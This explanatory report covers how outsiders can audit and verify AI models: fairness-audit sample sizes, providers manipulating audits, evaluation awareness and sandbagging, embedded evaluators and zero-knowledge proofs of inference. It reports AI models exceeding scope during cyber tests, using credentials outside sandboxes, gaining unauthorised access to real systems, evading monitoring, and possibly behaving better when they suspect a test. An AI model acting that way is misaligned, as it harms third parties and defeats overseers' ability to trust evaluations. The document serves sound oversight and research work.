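n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / w²

queries per group, where p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' rates of favourable answers. The number is highest when both rates are 50%. For a margin of 5 points, it is then 3.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 768 per group. If both rates are around 10%, about 277 per group is enough.

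If each résumé and each reply is about 1,000 tokens long, a query to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 4.8 cents, and two groups of 768 queries would cost about $74. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes 25 times as many queries, or about 19,200 per group, so establishing the gaps of 1 to 3 points in résumé scores took a very large experiment.

Auditing intersecting groups multiplies the number of queries needed. Two genders and four ethnic groups make eight combinations, which need about 6,100 queries. Even that is too few if the auditor plans to report the largest of the 28 pairwise gaps, because at least one of the 28 estimates is quite likely to be off by more than its margin of error. A simple correction raises the requirement to about 1,950 queries per combination, or 15,600 in total, which cost about $750.

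Pairing can greatly reduce the number needed, depending on how often the two members of a pair get different answers. If 10% of pairs do, about 154 pairs are enough for a 5-point margin. The reduction disappears if the model's answers are mostly random. A model that answers yes half the time regardless of the name will give different answers to half of all pairs, so the auditor needs 768 pairs again. A lower temperature or several replies per input can help.

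An auditor also needs enough different cases. Sending one résumé 768 times under different names gives a precise answer about that résumé, but the result may not hold for other résumés.

### If the provider changes the model after the audit

These sample sizes assume an honest provider. A company that could be fined has a reason to behave differently during an audit, and it often knows when one is under way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found.

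Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate stays accurate when the provider later switches to another model. In their framework, the model gives yes-or-no answers, and the auditor knows the population of inputs and the class of model, such as linear classifiers. The new model must belong to the same class. It must also repeat every answer the old one gave during the audit, because otherwise the auditor could catch the change by asking again.

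One of their examples shows how many more inputs an auditor may have to check if the provider can change the model after the audit. The model always refuses one group and may answer the other group's million possible inputs in any pattern. A small random sample is enough to estimate the gap between the groups' acceptance rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence, and the sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. But if the model refused everyone during the audit, the provider could switch to one that still refuses the inputs the auditor checked and accepts the rest of the second group. The auditor would have to check at least half a million inputs to keep the estimate within 25 points after such a switch.

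Auditors can do much better with simple models. For some linear classifiers with *d* input features, they can learn nearly the whole model with *d* × log(1/w) queries, up to a constant factor. The audit is then also manipulation-proof, because the provider can't change the model much without contradicting an earlier answer.

For more flexible models, choosing queries cleverly may not help, even if the provider is honest. Yan and Zhang measure flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If it is at least 1,600 and the margin *w* is 2.5 points or less, any strategy needs a number of queries proportional to 1/*w*² or the VC dimension, whichever is smaller. With fewer queries, there is some population and some model for which the estimate has more than a one-in-eight chance of missing by more than *w*. Random sampling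 also needs on the order of 1/*w*² queries, so it is close to the best possible method for very flexible models.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove a stronger result for manipulation-proof audits. Their main theorem assumes a finite set of inputs and a provider whose model can produce any pattern of answers to them. One answer then tells the auditor nothing about any other. If the auditor has checked a share f₁ of one group's inputs and f₀ of the other's, the range of gaps that the provider could still produce is

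2 − f₁ − f₀

Before the audit, the gap between the groups can be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200 points. After the auditor checks 10% of each group, the range is still 180 points, whichever 10% the auditor chose. No strategy can therefore beat random sampling.

A corollary extends the argument to models that can fit any audit set up to a certain size while making few errors elsewhere. It gives a lower limit on the range under any strategy, but it is slightly weaker than the main theorem because random sampling might not achieve that limit.

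Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much wider the gap can become after an audit of *B* queries. They also assume a fixed dataset and a provider that can produce any pattern of answers. Let *N* be the number of answers that the provider could change to widen the gap, namely refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other. If *s* is the size of the larger group, the gap can grow by at least

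(N − B) / s

Suppose there are 5,000 applicants in each group, and the model approves 50% of one and 45% of the other. Then *N* is 2,500 + 2,250, or 4,750. An auditor who makes 1,536 queries can estimate the 5-point gap to within 5 points, but the provider can later increase the gap by at least 64 points. This is true even if the auditor chooses the best possible queries, as if it already knew the answers. If the audit set also has to be balanced between the groups and reproduce the original gap to within 5 points, the possible increase is at least 78 points.

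The 64-point figure is consistent with the 2024 theorem, even though a random sample would leave room for an increase of about 80 points, because the theorem applies to the total range of changes in both directions. An auditor who concentrates on preventing a wider gap leaves the provider more room to reverse the gap, and the total range stays the same.

### Do these results apply to commercial language models?

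The assumption of a very flexible model probably fits large language models, because they can memorise a great deal and a provider can override selected replies without retraining. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the class of model is in the same position as one facing a model that can do anything. Most outsiders who test a closed-weight model don't know its class.

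The other assumptions fit less well. Nobody can list every prompt a language model might receive, so the share that an auditor checks is practically zero. The replies are text, which the auditor has to convert into yes or no. Replies to the same prompt also vary, so a different answer doesn't prove that the provider changed anything. These problems make a lasting guarantee harder to obtain than the theorems imply.

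The theorems are also too pessimistic because they describe a single audit, after which the auditor can only repeat old questions. They rule out a cheap audit that stays valid whatever the provider does next, but a customer can draw 1,536 new questions next month, pay another $74 and get a new estimate of the gap without telling the provider.

Real models may also leave less room for manipulation than the worst case. In experiments by Verma and colleagues with logistic regression and small neural networks, the gap grew less than their formula allows. Little room remained after about 50 queries for logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. But Godinot and colleagues found that the most flexible tree-based models came close to the theoretical maximum on two of three datasets, even after an audit of 10% of the data. Neither group tested language models.

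### A second source

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a provider that gives auditors a separate interface. If that interface is the auditor's only source of answers and the answers meet the fairness threshold, the auditor can't tell whether users get the same treatment. The auditor needs a second source that shows what users receive.

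The second source doesn't have to match the first perfectly. In an experiment on census data, the auditor matched the two sources by guessing people's gender from their names, and was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches, and one that had altered 10% of the answers would produce about 19. The method detected manipulation 70% of the time using 750 queries, 127 of them for comparisons. The auditor has to estimate the normal rate of mismatches independently, because a provider that could influence the estimate could pass off its changes as normal mismatches.

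This approach suits language models fairly well, because an ordinary paid account can serve as the second source. An outsider who uses only such an account already sees what customers see, unless the provider recognises the audit. The provider would easily notice hundreds of copies of one résumé under different names, which is another reason to use varied cases.

### Hiding which queries matter

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose an audit in which the provider knows the possible questions but not which ones the auditor will check. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers through *private information retrieval*, a technique that lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing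 which one.

In an ordinary audit, a few changed answers can be enough. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, changing two answers hides 0.01 of the gap, or one percentage point. The auditor can catch this with *canaries*, questions whose true answers it already knows from another source. If the provider alters *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of escaping the provider's notice, the chance of catching at least one change is

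1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

To hide half of a 16.4-point racial gap on COMPAS, a provider would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit. An auditor with 50 canaries would catch this 68% of the time. Hiding the questions raises that chance to 90%, under the paper's assumption of 156 changes among 2,778 candidates. It helped little on a hate speech dataset in which one group was only 8% of the total, where the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

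The 90% figure is probably too optimistic. The theorem behind it gives a number of changes sufficient for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, but fewer might be enough. In the COMPAS example, 156 changes would remove the whole gap instead of half. A rough calculation suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider the same 80% chance of passing, and the auditor would then catch it about 75% of the time, only modestly better than 68%.

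The cryptography is fast, but the provider has to cooperate, so this is a tool for regulators. A customer with an API key can't make a company commit to thousands of answers in advance. For a language model, the regulator and the provider would also have to agree on a fixed set of prompts, how to turn replies into decisions, and how to deal with random variation.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies fairness audits of several groups at once, where ordinary sampling needs more queries as the number of groups grows. Each query in the paper's method contains one person from every group, and the provider returns only the differences between its decisions. For some classes of model, an auditor who chooses these queries carefully needs fewer of them. This advantage disappears if the class is too flexible by a measure the paper defines,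 as language models seem likely to be.

The method also allows for a dishonest provider. The auditor sends several similar queries and takes the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS with a linear model, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the provider could alter answers with a probability of 40%. The guarantee holds only if that probability is below one half for every query and similar people usually get the same decision. A provider that altered most of its answers would break the first condition, and an auditor with no other source of answers could not detect it.

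## Safety results and the access needed to check them

A fairness auditor with an API key can query the model that customers use, but many safety results describe versions of a model that were never on sale, or events inside the developer's own network. Developers publish most of these results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model that describes how the company tested it.

### Results an API customer can repeat

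Refusal rates are the easiest safety results to repeat. The customer sends some harmful requests and some harmless ones that sound suspicious, then counts how often the model declines each kind. Factual error rates are nearly as easy to check if the developer used a public question set, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has short questions with a single correct answer.

Some agent tests also work through an API. A *prompt injection* is text hidden on a web page or in a file to take control of an agent. A customer can build such a page, ask the agent to summarise it and check whether the agent follows the hidden instructions.

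Very rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs comply with its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 replies. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, an outsider would need about 6,400 replies with no violations. A model with exactly the rate OpenAI estimates would fail this test 95% of the time, so a fair test would need many more replies. Those replies would have to be drawn from conversations that only OpenAI has.

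Outsiders can't check some other results, however much they spend. A developer may test an early version of a model that it later changes. It can search the model's reasoning, which customers often can't see, for signs of a plan to mislead someone. Only the developer has records of what the model did when employees used it on the company's code and servers.

### One risk report, claim by claim

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses such results to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic had not released. Ordinary customers could not query either model, but they could query Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5.

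The report makes eight claims about *misalignment*, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects the model's behaviour generally and "context-dependent" if it appears only in some situations.

| Claim | What a checker would need | What an API customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of how well both models can evade detection | Run similar tests on Fable 5, with its filters on |
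| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Records of misbehaviour in testing and internal use | Look for the same behaviour in public models |
| 3. Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Training details, and results from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave | Repeat any published behavioural tests on Fable 5 |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment is low | A wide search for situations that trigger it | Search a small part of the same space |
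| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring records, sandbox settings and code reviews | Almost nothing, except on harm from customers' own use |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | The same internal records | Nothing |
| 7. The report considers enough of the ways things could go wrong | The argument itself | Read it and look for gaps, without an API |
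| 8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low | Controls on who can change the training or the weights | Nothing |

An API customer could find evidence against the first four claims but could not confirm any of them. If Fable 5 sabotaged a customer's code in some unusual situation, that would be evidence against claim 4. A thousand sessions without sabotage would add little support for the claim, because that situation might not have come up. To check claims 5 and 6, the customer would need to see how Anthropic monitors its own systems.

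Anthropic lists weaknesses in its own case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This helps critics, but outsiders can't measure how serious that weakness is from the report alone.

### Bans, legal risk and filters

Safety researchers often have to send requests that a developer's terms of use forbid. The developer may then block the account, which can stop both the study and the researcher's other work with the model. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describing a review of seven major AI companies' policies and enforcement, says that many companies block certain requests and limit their models' functions to prevent researchers from finding safety problems. In most cases the companies are more likely trying to prevent misuse, but the effect on researchers is the same.

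Researchers may also face legal claims. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists copyright infringement, breach of contract and circumventing controls among the risks. It reports that several respondents to its consultation proposed a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect research into AI risks from such claims.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules, and to protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. Software companies already make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

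The promise about accounts is harder to implement, because someone who wants help with a weapon can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or nonprofits vouch for applicants, or offer a transparent appeals process. Vouching would help established academics more than journalists or independent testers. A safe harbour would also leave the filters in place, so protected researchers might still be unable to see how the underlying model behaves.

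Official testers can be given access to a model with its safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, in an exercise where the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

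That is 21% of runs, and with so few runs the underlying rate for this exercise could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. It is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary work. A customer who repeated the exercise on Fable 5 and saw nothing wrong could not tell whether the model had behaved better or the filters had blocked the behavior.

### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, warns that this could weaken the evidence from any safety test.

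The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. With so few other cases for comparison, it is hard to tell whether this suspicion changed the model's behavior, and the 96% figure alone doesn't show that it did.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 cases, the evaluator would expect about ten incidents among those 960 and two among the other 40. The overall rate would be about 1.2%, even though the rate in real use would be 5% if the model suspected nothing there. There is also a 13% chance that those 40 cases would include no incidents.

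A better score on a later model is therefore ambiguous. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Such a large drop probably reflects some real improvement, but suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

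An API customer has few ways to tell the two explanations apart. Realistic tasks may help, but a customer who can't see the model's reasoning can't tell whether they did. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that much of what researchers know about *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, comes from reading models' reasoning. An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity can also try to suppress the signals associated with suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

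Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit limited to questions and answers can't be rigorous. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures. One example is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which an auditor is very unlikely to type by chance.

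A developer who knows the test can also pass it easily by correcting the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A system may likewise pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its decision process is biased. Casper and colleagues add that explanations of a model's behaviour are often unreliable when based only on its outputs.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use the result to search for a prompt that defeats the model's safety training. With only an API, an auditor has to find such prompts by trial and error. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model doesn't normally show, and training records can help trace a problem to its cause. Withstanding white-box attacks is also stronger evidence that a model is safe, because most real attackers have less access.

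Cen and Alur take a more favourable view of black-box access and call it the minimum every auditor should have. Their main argument is that a reply containing dangerous advice is direct evidence of what the system does, while a worrying document in the training data is less conclusive because it may never affect an answer.

Cen and Alur see practical advantages in black-box audits, which don't require the company to reveal its algorithms or data. The same test works on different kinds of model, even after the developer changes its training methods. It costs less than the alternatives, so auditors can repeat it often, and they can try hypothetical cases before anyone is harmed. But Cen and Alur accept that a black-box audit can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice. They recommend adding other evidence, such as log probabilities, where the question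 requires it.

Which side is right depends on the claim. One saved reply can refute the claim that a model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but no number of refusals can prove it, because the model might give them if the request were worded differently. Casper and colleagues are right about most important safety claims, because these are claims that something is absent or very rare. Cen and Alur's argument is stronger for claims about ordinary behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmless medical questions.

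Both positions also serve someone's interests. The paper by Casper and colleagues has 21 authors, three of whom worked at Apollo Research, which needs access to do its work. On the other side, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call it unsubstantiated.

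### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. NTIA warns that outside access can also expose trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

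Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Running the test on the developer's computers could reveal the questions, but sending the model to the evaluator instead puts the weights at risk.

Casper and colleagues describe some compromises. An auditor could run any analysis on the model through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Contracts could impose penalties for leaks, as they do in other industries with audits. These measures protect the weights better than they protect ideas, because an auditor can't unlearn how a company trains its models.

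### What invited reviewers have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report, which used a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

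METR's October review of the misalignment claims in Anthropic's August risk report was fairly light and based solely on the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

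The reviewers saw examples that were left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, and could not have discovered the mistake by querying a model.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered that section of the August report. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

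METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test in which two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

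Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents mentioned above. While collecting material for METR, staff noticed transcripts that the search had missed, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

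Customers had no way to find these incidents. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing such cases but notes that outside the companies "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". Most of the evidence that nothing worse occurred at Anthropic still comes from the company's own search.

### The 2026 access agreements

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company and examine its internal systems as well as its finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because a model may cause harm inside the company long before its release. It adds that the danger may depend on procedures outsiders can't see, such as how staff respond to a warning.

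The two most detailed sets of terms are Anthropic's with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo Research.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, within an agreed scope |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
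| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether important findings depend on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

These terms are better than those for METR's October review, when Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use that right or redact anything. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

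Anthropic has already used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern in a report on how fast a company's research is moving. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it also said that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

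OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research and three other organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity. The fourth, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it published in September include time to fix problems before the findings appear, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a published safety claim was wrong.

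Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. The rule protects against misunderstandings and office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from employees who disagree with the company.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main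 audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### Independence and evidence

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to invite several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

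Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's more detailed standard still has large gaps. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that evaluators can resist the pressure to soften their reports in order to keep their access. It doesn't show how often others give in, because outsiders can't tell a softened report from a sincere one. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure, since the company could no longer choose whom to invite back.

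Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes another objection in its title. The number of evaluators on site, or the number of documents they opened, doesn't show that a model is safe. In METR's October review, for example, the reviewers saw more than the public did and still found the case inadequate. To use a reviewer's conclusion as evidence, a reader needs to know what the reviewer tested, what result would have changed the conclusion, and how much of the supporting material the company supplied or removed.

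### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or if it is investigating a risk that could affect society widely. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

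The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that a company has never released. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could examine models sold in Europe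 but might not be able to examine some of the experiments behind the most worrying safety results.

The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so even after a thorough investigation, the public might see only a decision and a summary, without the evidence a third party would need to repeat the analysis.

### What an ordinary user can verify

Customers can measure how the service behaves on their own work. For example, a clinic could send 500 harmless medical questions to Claude Fable 5.2 and count the refusals. At 300 tokens per question and 1,000 per reply, this would cost about $21. If the model refused 5% of the questions, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. This result would be more useful to the clinic than the refusal rate in a system card.

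The customer can also try to reproduce a specific published failure. Success shows that the problem still exists. If the attempt fails, the developer may have fixed the problem, but a new filter or ordinary variation in the replies could also be the reason.

When users can't check a safety result themselves, they have to decide whom to trust, but they can at least check the terms of the review. A published review should disclose the model version, the period of access, whether the safeguards were on, and any payment, veto or redactions. If a system card reports only that an outside organisation tested the model, and that organisation has published nothing itself, the result is still a first-party claim.

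## Proving a score without releasing the weights

When an outside evaluator confirms a developer's score, the public still has to trust the evaluator. Several technical proposals would let a developer keep its weights private and publish evidence that anyone can check.

Most methods for proving a score without releasing the weights start with a *commitment*. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the result. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find other weights that match it or recover the weights from it. The fingerprint doesn't show what the model can do, but later evidence can refer to it to identify the weights.

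*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a protocol by Daniel Kang and colleagues in which the developer commits to its model and the customer commits to a set of test questions. The customer reveals the questions only after both have committed. The developer then has to prove that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy, or it loses a deposit. It can't train the model on the revealed questions, because the model would no longer match the commitment.

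### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, which here are the weights. Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. A checker can choose a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If C contains an error, a random r will almost always reveal it, provided the checker draws r from a large enough set of numbers. Proof systems for language models use more complex random tests, which work from the commitment instead of the matrices.

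South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmark scores:

1. The developer converts the model into a *circuit*, a fixed list of arithmetic steps, and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the benchmark in the usual way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each answer, it makes a proof that a model with the published fingerprint gives this output for this input.
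4. It publishes all the answers and proofs, or makes a further proof that covers only the final accuracy.
5. A customer who later doubts a reply can ask for a proof that the same model produced it.

Publishing the answers in step 4 lets outsiders calculate other results, such as error rates for different groups, but a rival could train a model on those answers. Proving only the average could hide gaps between groups like those Gender Shades found.

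The method was slow in 2024. The largest model that South and colleagues list, part of an image generator, had about 1.07 million parameters and took 142 seconds per proof. A language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds per token and needed a 219 GB key. At that rate, a 100-token answer would have taken about 77 hours unless several machines shared the work.

### FlashProve and Sable

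Proofs now work on much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, an even larger model.

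*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove about 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The hardware and the exact tasks differed, so the times aren't directly comparable. But VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's.

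FlashProve still leaves out much of what a benchmark needs. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that by default a proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a saved reply, but by a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. Solberg built a competing system, but anyone can check these points against FlashProve's published code.

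If the model answers each GPQA Diamond question with a single letter, one token per question is enough. Even at the full 1,024-token limit, proofs for all 198 questions would take about half an hour to generate on one GPU at 110 tokens per second, and about an hour to check. But a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before each answer would far exceed that limit.

Sable, Solberg's system, handles longer texts. It proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, using 6.4 cents of GPU time, and a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds. At the same hourly price, proving one run of GPQA Diamond with 16,384-token sequences would cost about $55. Any developer could afford that for a published score, even if an overhead of 41 to 50 times is too much for proving every customer request. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak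 after about 20,000 proofs, so the current version suits only open-weight models.

Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers, because a proof needs arithmetic with exactly one correct result. The new version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in FlashProve's two tests, and at 13.7% in Sable's test of Qwen2.5-32B. Benchmark scores may change less. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

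Even 1.7 points exceeds the average gap of 1.1 points between developers' GPQA Diamond scores and Epoch AI's. A developer would therefore have to publish the provable version's score and serve that version to customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving replies from ordinary serving software, including random sampling and hidden prompts. So far, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, has taken 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not finished showing that the fastest version keeps the weights hidden.

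*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the checker examines only part of a committed computation. Committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for Llama-2-7B. But each check reveals the weights it examines, which the developer of a closed model may not accept.

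A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the developer with trust in the cryptography and the checking software. FlashProve's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

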